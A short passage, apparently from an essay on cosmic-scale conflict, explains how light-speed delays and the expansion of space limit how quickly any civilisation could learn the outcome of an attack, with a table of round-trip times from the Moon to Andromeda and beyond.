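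Distance also limits the pace of any war that follows. A laser beam takes d/c to cover a distance d, where c is the speed of light, and light from the target takes just as long to return, so an attacker must wait at least 2d/c to learn whether an attack worked. An invasion fleet travelling at 10% of light speed takes 10d/c to arrive, and news of the outcome takes another d/c to return, for a total of 11d/c.

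Calculations for travel between galaxies must account for the expansion of space during the trip. A civilisation could never learn the result of a laser attack on a target that is now more than 8.25 billion light-years away, which is half the radius of the reachable universe. For a fleet travelling at 10% of light speed, the limit is 1.5 billion light-years. A government that attacked Andromeda would have to pursue the same goal for at least five million years to learn whether it had won.

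| Target | Laser attack and news of the result | Fleet and news of the result |
|---|---|---|
| Moon | 2.6 seconds | about 3 days with today's rockets |
| Mars | 6 to 45 minutes | about 7 months with today's rockets |
| Proxima Centauri | 8.5 years | 47 years at 10% of light speed |
| Frontier 255 light-years away | 510 years | 2,800 years at 10% of light speed |
| Far edge of the Galaxy | about 150,000 years | about 840,000 years at 10% of light speed |
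| Andromeda | 5 million years | 28 million years at 10% of light speed |
| Civilisation a billion light-years away | 2.1 billion years | about 19 billion years at 10% of light speed |
| Anything beyond 8.25 billion light-years | news never returns | fleet never arrives at 10% of light speed |
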